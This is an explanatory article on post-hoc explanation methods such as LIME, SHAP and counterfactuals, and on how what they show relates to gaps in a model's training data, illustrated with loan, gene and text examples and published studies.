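# How explanations of AI models relate to their training data and knowledge gaps

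## What are post-hoc explanations, training data and knowledge gaps?

A post-hoc explanation is a description of a machine learning model's behaviour, produced after training by a method that is not part of the model. An applicant rejected by a bank's model may want one, and so may a scientist who has trained a model on gene measurements and hopes to learn about the genes. People can rarely understand a model by reading it directly. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image classifiers and chatbots, may carry out millions of multiplications for one prediction, too many for a person to follow.

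Because a model learns from examples, people also use explanations of the model to infer which patterns the examples contained and what they lacked. How well this works depends on how closely the examples determine the model, and they usually determine it only loosely.

### Many models fit the same examples

Training begins with a family of functions and a set of examples, called the training data. A bank's examples might be past loans, each pairing an input (the borrower's income, debts and so on) with a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The functions differ only in their weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training changes the weights in small steps until the average error on the examples is small. The bank then measures the error on a test set, made up of loans from the same records that it kept out of training. A large language model usually learns in much the same way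 from text, with the next word or word fragment as the label.

This procedure doesn't single out one function. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic in which people pass the disease on at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.45 with a $D$ of 4. Both pairs fit the early counts but forecast different epidemics. D'Amour and colleagues plot two such fits whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of $D$ in the training run determined which fit it produced. The simulated data came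 from the same equations as the model, so a poor choice of model can't explain the difference.

The same looseness appears in real data. The team built 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure. The scores differed in the variant they used to represent each cluster of highly correlated genetic variants. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. Their performance varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British, and a score's performance on one group hardly predicted its performance on the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

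Statisticians call the set of roughly equally good models the Rashomon set, after the 1950 film that tells four incompatible versions of one murder. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it relative to a reference model $f_0$ that performs well enough: the set holds every model in the family $\mathcal{F}$ whose test error is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the reference,

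$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f_0) + \epsilon\}.$$

Two models in the set can make different decisions about the same person, with one refusing a loan that the other grants. They can also make the same decisions about everyone for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions on every data point, though gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A correct explanation of either model would mislead anyone who took it as the only explanation of the credit data.

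### Queries, internals and training data

Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for anyone to read and need no separate explanation method. For other models, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from the method, not the model. The explanation can be wrong about the model, and what it can get right depends partly on what the method can use: queries to the model, the model's internals, or the training data.

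A method that uses only queries changes the applicant's details, runs the model on the altered versions and records the new risk scores. Such a method is model-agnostic, because it works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. It can produce a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would change the decision. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with 4,000 less in debt. It can also produce a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, switches parts of the input on and off, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

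An internal method (many textbooks say "model-specific") reads the model's weights, gradients or activations. If the bank uses logistic regression, the method needs only the weights. Suppose the weight on the share of income that goes to debt payments is 0.03 per percentage point, and the applicant's share is 45%, compared with an average of 20%. That feature adds $0.03 \times 25 = 0.75$ to the log odds of default relative to the average. In a neural network, no single weight is that easy to interpret, so researchers often use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input.

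They also work with activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. The bank could train one to test whether an applicant's sex can be recovered from the activations of a model that never had sex as an input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few items from a large list of learned concepts. One such list contained an item for the Golden Gate Bridge.

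*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) collects known weaknesses of both tools from earlier work. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random seeds produce different lists. The team has a reason to emphasize these weaknesses because it builds a competing kind of model, with labelled concepts in place from the start of training, but the difference between presence and use is real.

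Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, so with access to the training data, it can look for the past loans behind the refusal. The most direct method removes one past loan, retrains the model and records how the applicant's score changes. Retraining large models takes far too much computation, so an influence function instead uses a formula to estimate how the output would change if one example had more or less weight. Attribution might indicate that the refusal depended mainly on a dozen borrowers with similar debts who defaulted. Finding past loans that *resemble* the application is easier, but it gives weaker evidence of what influenced the refusal. Madsen and colleagues, whose system retrieves training text by similarity, explicitly do not claim that the retrieved text influenced the output.

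These methods can also be sorted by what they score. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for input features, training examples and components inside the model, and shows that the same few techniques (perturbing something, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation) work for all three. Methods that score the same thing can still differ by source. A feature attribution may come from queries, as with LIME, or from gradients, which require access to the model's internals, so its form does not reveal how much access the method had to the model.

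Language models can also be asked to explain themselves. A self-explanation is a model's own statement about its reasons, knowledge or confidence. It does not fit the definition of a post-hoc explanation well, because the model itself produces it, and nothing in ordinary training requires the stated reasons to match the computation that produced the answer.

### The function, the data and the world

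An explanation can also make claims about the model, the data or the world. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes these as layers. People record part of the world as data, training turns the data into a model, and the explanation is the top layer. For the refused applicant, a claim about the model would be that it raises its risk score as debts rise. A claim about the data would be that borrowers with larger debts defaulted more often in the bank's records. A claim about the world would be that debt causes default. This last claim could be false even if the other two are true, for instance if people who lose their jobs both borrow more and stop repaying.

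Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how easily one method slides between function and data. The method computes Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint gain among players. Here the players are the $M$ features. They join one at a time, and a feature's score is the average change in the model's expected output when it joins:

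$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup i) - v(S^R)\right]$$

where $R$ runs over all possible orders, $S^R$ is the set of features that joined before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The trouble lies in "expected". To compute $v(S)$ one must fill in the unknown features somehow. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known ones. The observational version uses values that tend to go with the known ones in the data.

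Interventional and observational values can differ substantially even for a simple model. Let the risk score be $3x_1$, where $x_1$ is debt, and let $x_2$ be the number of credit cards, which the model ignores. Suppose that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.8, and that the applicant has a value of 1 for each. The interventional values are 3 for debt and 0 for cards. For the observational values, knowing only the number of cards raises the expected score from 0 to 2.4, and averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 1.8 for debt and 1.2 for cards. Both values for cards are correct, since the 0 describes the function and the 1.2 describes the records, where the number of cards carries information about risk.

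Chen and colleagues tested both versions. On real loans from the lending site LendingClub, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking, as expected, because changing a feature that the model ignores does nothing. Their other test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000 plus noise. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. They could check the ranking against the right answer only because they had made up the response themselves, and observational credit also goes to genes that don't affect the response but happen to vary together with one that does. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing which genes to test, but it doesn't establish which ones are causal.

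Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better methods will not close this remaining gap between explanations and the world. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Even perfect scores on both would not show how the phenomenon itself works. The two credit-scoring models illustrate the argument. They make the same predictions for different reasons, so accurate prediction cannot show which model's reasons, if either's, match what makes people repay. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, provided that independent theory or experiment can support or refute it.

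### Gaps in the data and gaps in the model

A coverage gap is a kind of input, fact or combination that the training data contain rarely or not at all. For tables of numbers, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, turn the idea into a test. Scale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, choose a distance $\rho$ and a number $k$, and count the training examples $t$ that lie within $\rho$ of the input $q$. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ covers $q$ if

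$$|\{t \in \mathcal{D} : \Delta(t, q) \le \rho\}| \ge k$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between two points. Someone who knows the field has to choose $\rho$, $k$ and the attributes that count. An input that fails the test is one example of an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike those the model trained on.

A knowledge gap is something the trained model does not know or cannot do, regardless of what its training data contained. Knowledge gaps often occur alongside gaps in the data. Asudeh and colleagues cite a model trained on criminal records that was more than 75% accurate overall but did worse than random guessing on Hispanic women, a group with too few records in the data.

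A gap in the training data doesn't always leave a gap in the model's knowledge. If every past borrower with a high income repaid, the model will probably be right about an applicant who earns twice as much as any of them. More generally, Asudeh and colleagues argue that sparse data is likely to be harmless far from the boundary between two classes. Similarly, a language model whose training text names Anna's mother, and elsewhere that woman's mother, may correctly name Anna's grandmother even if no document says who she is.

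A model can also fail where its training data has no gaps in coverage. If a group has plenty of examples but their labels are bad, the model will perform poorly on that group. A small language model may fail to retain a fact that appears explicitly in its training text. A training run can end on a poor model from the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, even though the set contains a better one. Counting examples will not reveal any of these failures, and a wrong answer does not by itself show that anything was missing from the data.

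### Four kinds of coverage gap

The simplest knowledge gap is a region of inputs with no training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, trained two classifiers on a two-dimensional version of the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements. Both reached 78% accuracy on the test set, but they behaved differently away from the training points. One had a small pocket of one class deep inside another class's region, and the other assigned a far corner to a class with no examples nearby. A counterfactual explanation that falls in such an area describes the classifier correctly, but no training example supports it. IBM's *Inaccessible training data risk for AI* warns that explanations made without the training data are more likely to be incorrect. The problem here is narrower, because the explanation is accurate but doesn't show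 whether data support it.

A rare fact is harder to detect by counting neighbours. The birthday of a village mayor might appear in one document out of billions. Thousands of other documents may closely resemble that one in topic and style without containing the date, so the neighbour count is high even though the fact is rare.

Training data can also lack counterexamples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer predicted the label.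 Every training picture showed the object's shape, but none showed a star at the top left, which would have ruled out the position rule. Position here is a shortcut (or spurious signal), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Grass is likewise a shortcut for recognizing cows if the training data has no photographs of cows elsewhere, such as on a beach, and more pictures of cows in meadows would not fill that gap.

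Last, a whole concept may be missing from the training data. A concept here is any unit of meaning a person would recognise, as broad as politics or as narrow as a way of counting ballots. Suppose a bank's loan records date from before people could borrow through instalment apps, so they have no column for that kind of debt. An applicant who owes a lot through these apps may look ordinary on every existing column, and a coverage test on those columns will then pass her.

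## What does a model-agnostic explanation say about inputs the model never saw?

A model-agnostic method can examine a model only by feeding it inputs, and it has to make up most of them. To measure how much the refused applicant's debt counted, it might run the bank's model on a version of her with someone else's debt, then on a version with someone else's age. Some of these versions describe people who could not exist. The model still returns a risk score for each of them, because a trained function gives an output for every input, even where no training example constrained that output.

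An explanation built from such scores can reflect the bank's records as well as the function. How much it reflects the records depends on how the method generates its inputs and what it takes from the training data to do so.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that a complicated function may look almost straight close to a single input. LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many altered copies, often thousands. For each copy it picks at random how many parts to keep and which ones, deletes the other words or greys out the other patches, and runs the model on what remains. Last, it fits a linear function $g$ to the model's outputs by minimizing

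$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $z$ an altered copy, and $z'$ a list with a one for each part kept in the copy and a zero for each part removed. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy's distance $D$ from the original grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$, so closer copies count more in the fit. The explanation consists of the coefficients of $g$, and $\Omega(g)$ limits how many parts it may use.

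Ribeiro and his co-authors tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME identified the word by querying the model, but the researchers had to count its occurrences in the training data to learn why the model used it.

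The text and image versions of LIME need no training data. The version for tables does, because a value such as an applicant's age can't be deleted like a word and has to be replaced with another number. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the default software chooses that number. The software splits each column of the training data into bins (four by default) that hold equal shares of the examples, and records the mean and variance in each bin. To make an altered applicant, it picks a bin at random for each column separately and draws a number from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and variance, cut off at the bin's edges. LIME then fits its linear model using only whether each number fell in the same bin as the original.

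The method takes only these statistics from the training data, and they describe each column separately. Suppose age and years of work experience always fall in matching bins, so the youngest quarter of borrowers is also the least experienced. LIME picks the two bins independently, so they match in only one out of four altered applicants. The rest have a combination of age and experience that nobody in the records has.

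The weights don't correct for this. In the default software, a copy's weight is $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features that changed bin and $\nu$ is a constant, so the weight doesn't depend on whether the copy makes sense. Suppose the applicant is 58 with 35 years of experience. A copy aged 22 with 35 years of experience is impossible, but it gets more weight than a copy aged 22 with one year of experience, because only one feature changed instead of two.

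Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that, with very many samples, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model ignores, and that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. These reassuring results concern the function the model computes. But they also proved that the explanation depends on the input only through its bins, whose edges come from the training data. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation even if the model scores them differently.

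### Shapley values and the background set

A Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the features can join. Grouping the orders by which features joined before $i$ turns that average into a sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ is again the expected output with only the features in $S$ known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ join before $i$. With three features, the empty set gets a weight of 1/3, each single feature 1/6, and the pair 1/3. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

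Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a version called SHAP. They defined $v(S)$ as the expected output *given* the known features, which requires knowing what ages go with what incomes, what debts go with both, and so on for every subset. That is hard to compute, so they offered a shortcut, which is to treat the features as independent. One then takes a background set of $B$ training examples and averages:

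$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}).$$

SHAP keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $S$ and takes the rest from a background example $b$, which is a row of the training data. The values from $b$ are consistent with each other, since they come from one person, but they may not be consistent with hers.

The choice of background set changes the scores. The bank's logistic regression gave the applicant's debt-payment share of 45% a score of 0.75, relative to an average share of 20%. If the bank used only refused applicants as the background, and their average share was 40%, the same share would score 0.15 under the same model. Both scores are correct, but they compare her with different people.

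Twenty features have more than a million subsets, usually too many to evaluate. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimated Shapley values with a weighted linear fit on a sample of subsets, as in LIME, and proved which weights recover them. A subset of $s$ of the $M$ features gets a weight of $(M-1)\big/\left[\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\right]$. This method, Kernel SHAP, is similar enough to LIME that most of what follows about made-up inputs applies to both.

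### Two features that always agree

With the shortcut, SHAP computes interventional Shapley values. Without it, the values are conditional, the more common term for what Chen and colleagues call observational. A small example shows what each can detect. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each take the value 0 or 1, are equal in every training example, and have a mean of 0.5. The only training inputs are then (0,0) and (1,1). Let their labels be 0 and 1, respectively. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ all fit the data perfectly. The table gives their outputs and both kinds of Shapley values for the input (1,1).

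| Function | Output at (0,0) and (1,1) | Output at (1,0) and (0,1) | Conditional values | Interventional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 2 and −1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, −0.5 |

For the conditional values, if either feature is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too. The first feature added therefore raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.25, whichever function the model computes.

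To calculate the interventional values, we break the link between the features. For $2x_1 - x_2$, if we fix $x_1$ at 1 and draw $x_2$ from the background, $x_2$ is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The outputs are then 2 and 1, so the expected output is 1.5. Fixing only $x_2$ at 1 gives outputs of −1 and 1, which average 0. The first feature adds 1 whether we fix it first ($1.5 - 0.5$) or second ($1 - 0$), and the second feature subtracts 0.5. Chen and colleagues' formula for linear models gives the same numbers. It is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its mean.

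So the interventional values tell the three functions apart. They can do so only through the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which appear nowhere in the data. If the model's output is $a$ at (1,0) and $b$ at (0,1), the interventional values work out to

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{4}.$$

Training fixes everything in these formulas except $a$ and $b$. The only information the interventional values add to the conditional ones is how the model behaves where it had no training examples.

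That information can be useful. If the two features stop matching after the bank starts using the model, an applicant with (1,0) will get an output of 1, 0 or 2 depending on which function the bank has, and the conditional values don't show the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values for a different purpose, to check for bias, since a model without access to a sensitive feature can still depend on it through others. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four measurements in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. When they included the index among the features to explain, its conditional values were not zero, because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features the model uses.

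### What fixes the output on an unseen input

A trained network has some value for $a$ and $b$, even though no example determined them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that such values depend largely on the random starting weights and on choices the designer made before training. Their clearest example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word's importance, an explanation method replaces it with a placeholder that stands for a hidden word and records how the output changes. Because each input is only one word, the altered input is always the placeholder alone. Every explanation therefore compares the model's output for the original word with its output for the placeholder, and no sentiment example determined the second output,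 because the placeholder never appeared alone in this training.

Earlier critics objected that when accuracy drops after a method removes features, one can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the strangeness of the altered input. Hase and his co-authors disagree in the case of a single trained model, because changing the features unambiguously changed that model's output. They object instead that people who read that a word was "important" expect this to reflect what the model learned from data, and if the score depends on the random seed, it reflects something else. This seems right, but it undermines only the claim about what the model learned from data, not the claim about how the model's output depends on its input.

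They address this by also training the model on inputs with missing words. For each training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 0.7 points on average. On inputs with words removed, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

The scores researchers use to grade explanations also changed. One common score measures how far the model's confidence falls when the supposedly important words are removed. Hase and colleagues found that, for explanations from a simple random search, this score was up to 24 points lower on the specially trained models. They conclude that when a model has never seen inputs with words removed, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. A high score on an ordinary model may therefore partly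 measure how erratic the model is on incomplete inputs.

The remedy has an effect that Hase and colleagues don't discuss. Training on fragments with the original labels pushes the model's output for a fragment towards the probability of the label given the remaining words. For an ideal model, that probability is exactly the $v(S)$ of the conditional Shapley values. So an explanation that only deletes words comes closer to conditional Shapley values, because the model learns to estimate these probabilities during training. But someone has to train the model this way, so the remedy doesn't help a bank that wants to explain a model it bought. Hase and colleagues also don't guarantee that it removes all influence of the random seed.

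Explanations can also become less faithful to a model when unfamiliar inputs occur naturally, rather than being generated by the explanation method. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) measured how well explanations of a wildlife classifier matched its behaviour. The score fell from 0.778 to 0.584 on photographs from camera locations outside the training data. However, the study used a method that relies on the model's internals, not a model-agnostic one.

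### Restricting Shapley values to realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, propose using conditional values instead of spliced inputs. The manifold is the surface near which real data lie; in the two-feature example, it consists of the points (0,0) and (1,1). They point out that adding an expression that equals zero on the manifold, such as $x_1 - x_2$ in the example, to any model leaves its outputs on real data unchanged. Every function $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ therefore fits the data, and its interventional values are $0.5(1+c)$ and $-0.5c$. A developer who wants the first feature to score zero can choose $c = -1$.

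If $x_1$ is a person's sex and $x_2$ a perfect stand-in for it, that choice makes the model appear not to use sex, without changing any of its decisions. Frye and his co-authors tested something similar on US census records. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty whenever flipping the person's recorded sex changed the output. The second model agreed with the first on 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two models were similar.

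Here too the interventional value correctly describes the function, whose output no longer changes when only the entry for sex does. But the zero does not mean that the model treats men and women alike. From the conditional value, an auditor could tell that the decisions still vary with sex, but not whether the model reads that entry or gets the information elsewhere.

A second experiment tested whether splicing leads to errors. The team generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. The interventional explanations failed this test for a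 quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. Splicing a normal point whose readings are near 0 with a normal point whose readings are near 1 produces an outlier, so the interventional method was averaging over outliers created by the splicing.

Frye's team calls the interventional explanations in this test unambiguously incorrect. They are wrong about why the point is unusual, which is a fact about the data. But the test doesn't show that they are wrong about what the detector does with spliced points, which someone debugging the detector might want to know.

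The team also used survey data about drug use to train a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. These gains agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten features. So for a model that predicts well, conditional values show which features in the data carry information about the label.

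The main disadvantage of the conditional version, according to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), is that someone has to estimate which feature values go together. Frye's team offers two ways to do this. One is to train a generative network to fill in the missing features realistically. The other is to train a network to predict the model's output directly from partial inputs, and this was more accurate on all four datasets in their comparison. On the drug survey, its mean squared error was 0.0441, against 0.0634 for splicing and a best possible value of 0.0436. They could compute the best possible value only because the survey has ten yes-or-no features, which let them look up matching people in the data.

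Most applicants have few exact matches, and unusual ones have the fewest. Estimates of what normally goes with a rare combination of age and debt therefore rest on little data, and these are the cases where splicing would do the most harm. Using a large pre-trained model to make the estimates may only shift the problem to gaps in that model's training data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) checks estimates from TabPFN, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables, against simulations in which the true values are known. The paper suggests that TabPFN's training data may have included too few tables with entire columns missing, which this task requires.

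Chen and colleagues report a faster method for the gene data. Their sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and computing conditional values for it took six hours on a laptop. Fitting a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, took seconds, and its interventional values recovered the causal genes about as well. This works when the purpose is to learn about genes and researchers can choose the model, but it would not help explain a loan decision that a particular model has already made.

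Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for managing financial risk because interventional ones evaluate the model at points that never occur. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether one wants to know about the model or the data, which fits the two-feature example better than either general recommendation.

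People who use explanations may not share the researchers' concern with realism. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) had analysts rate several versions of Shapley values. They found one version clearest, perhaps because its logic is easier to follow. That version draws every missing feature separately, so even the borrowed values may not fit together, and it produces more unrealistic inputs than ordinary splicing does. Clarity is a poor guide here because readers cannot tell from the scores that impossible people were used to compute them.

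### Counterfactuals that no training example supports

A counterfactual explanation gives one specific input, which makes the question of realism more concrete. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual $e$ *justified* if a path connects it to a real example without crossing a decision boundary. Formally, a training example $a$ that the classifier $f$ gets right justifies $e$ if $f(e) = f(a)$ and there is a continuous path from $a$ to $e$, not necessarily straight, along which $f$ always predicts that same class.

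Suppose the method's counterfactual is the applicant with 4,000 less debt. It is justified if the details of some real borrower who repaid could be changed gradually into those of the counterfactual, with the model granting the loan at every step. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model grants loans but which contains no such borrower.

No one can check every point on a path by querying a model, so the test uses a chain of points, each within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the next. For an input $x$, it proceeds as follows:

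1. Find the training example $a_0$ that is closest to $x$ among those that the model correctly assigns to another class, and draw a ball around $x$ that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points evenly in the ball, run the model on them, and keep those that get the same class as $a_0$.
3. Link all kept points that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. Those with a chain to $a_0$ are justified.
4. For any group left over, widen the search in shells out to the next closest training example of that class, and continue until the group connects to one or stops growing.

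Groups that never connect are unjustified. Laugel's team ran the test on four datasets, using a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on each. On the Boston housing data, they also used a support vector classifier, which draws smoother boundaries. Between 29% and 81% of the test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby.

An input counts in that figure if even one sampled point near it falls in a pocket, so the figure doesn't show how often an applicant would receive a bad explanation. On the recidivism data, 81% of the inputs were at risk, but an average of 27% of the sampled counterfactual points around an input were unjustified, with wide variation between inputs. The team therefore ran a second test on inputs where this share was above 25%. They generated counterfactuals with three published methods, HCLS, Growing Spheres and LORE, and checked whether each counterfactual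 was justified.

| Dataset and classifier | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Justified, HCLS | Justified, Growing Spheres | Justified, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vectors | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
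| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Even for these vulnerable inputs, most of the counterfactuals were justified, and on the recidivism data nearly all were. The figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the methods "fail". The methods can produce unjustified counterfactuals, and a method that only queries the model cannot detect when this has happened. Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest possible counterfactual, did no better than the others on any dataset. HCLS looks for points that the model classifies with high confidence, and LORE tries to change few features. The team suggests that accepting a counterfactual farther from the input improves the chance that it is connected to real examples.

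The justification test finds isolated pockets but doesn't measure how far a counterfactual is from the training data. A logistic regression has a single straight boundary, so each side is one connected region and every counterfactual is justified, as Laugel and colleagues note. That includes an applicant with an income a thousand times higher than any in the records. The test also needs the training data, and the team designed it for tables with few columns.

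Most methods that tie counterfactuals to data measure the distance instead. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes two common approaches. One estimates how probable the counterfactual is under the training distribution, and the other measures how far it lies from its nearest training examples, sometimes only those of the same class. *CONFEX* (2025), a method for generating counterfactuals with statistical guarantees, scores realism by the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. These measures would catch the applicant with the impossible income. A measure that uses examples of every class could still miss a small pocket of "grant" among refused applicants, because the pocket has plenty of neighbours. The two kinds of check catch different failures, so a careful test would use both.

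According to *CEL* (2026), counterfactual methods have been difficult to compare because studies used different models, data splits and measures. *CEL* is a shared benchmark that scores counterfactuals on whether they change the decision, how many features they alter and how far they move from the original input. It also scores them on density and outlier status.

A realistic counterfactual may also show more about the network used to generate it than about the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) illustrates this by comparing two methods. REVISE searches inside a second network that has learned to generate realistic examples from the training data, so the quality of its counterfactuals depends on that network. ECCCo searches the inputs directly and aims for counterfactuals that are as faithful as possible to the classifier. The paper proposes using faithful counterfactuals as feedback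 while training the classifier, until they also become plausible. Like the remedy for text, this makes the explanations more realistic by changing the model being explained.

### Error bars on explanations

Someone who runs LIME twice on the same applicant can get two different explanations, because LIME draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users of LIME overlook. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, respond by putting an interval around each score. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the model's output on an altered copy $z$ as

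$$y = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

where $\phi$ holds the scores and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the linear fit gets wrong, with more error allowed for distant copies. Bayesian statistics then gives a range of plausible values for each score and a separate estimate of how badly a straight line fits the model near this input. The central values are the same ones that LIME or Kernel SHAP would give.

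For one person in a dataset on reoffending, the intervals from 100 altered copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to rank sex first. The method can also estimate how many more queries it needs to reach a given interval width. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes about four times as many. Across several datasets, Slack's team reports that the explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP.

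These intervals cover uncertainty from having run too few queries. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of queries grows, the interval around each score shrinks to zero, and the error term comes to reflect only how far the model is from linear. Neither quantity depends on whether the altered copies resemble the training data. The function $2x_1 - x_2$ is exactly linear, so with enough queries BayesLIME would report the weights 2 and −1 with no uncertainty of either kind, even though half of the possible on-and-off combinations never occur in the data. An interval that reflected uncertainty about those missing combinations would have to come from explaining several models that fit the data equally well. For the three functions in the example, the interventional value of the first feature would then range from 0 to 1.

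## Can an explanation show what the model learned from its data, including shortcuts?

An explanation of what a model learned has to differ between models that learned different things. Suppose a bank trains one model on its past loans, then shuffles the "repaid" and "defaulted" labels so that they have nothing to do with the borrowers, and trains a second model. A method that gives the same scores for both models can't be showing what the first one learned about lending. Some popular methods for explaining image classifiers have trouble with this minimum test.

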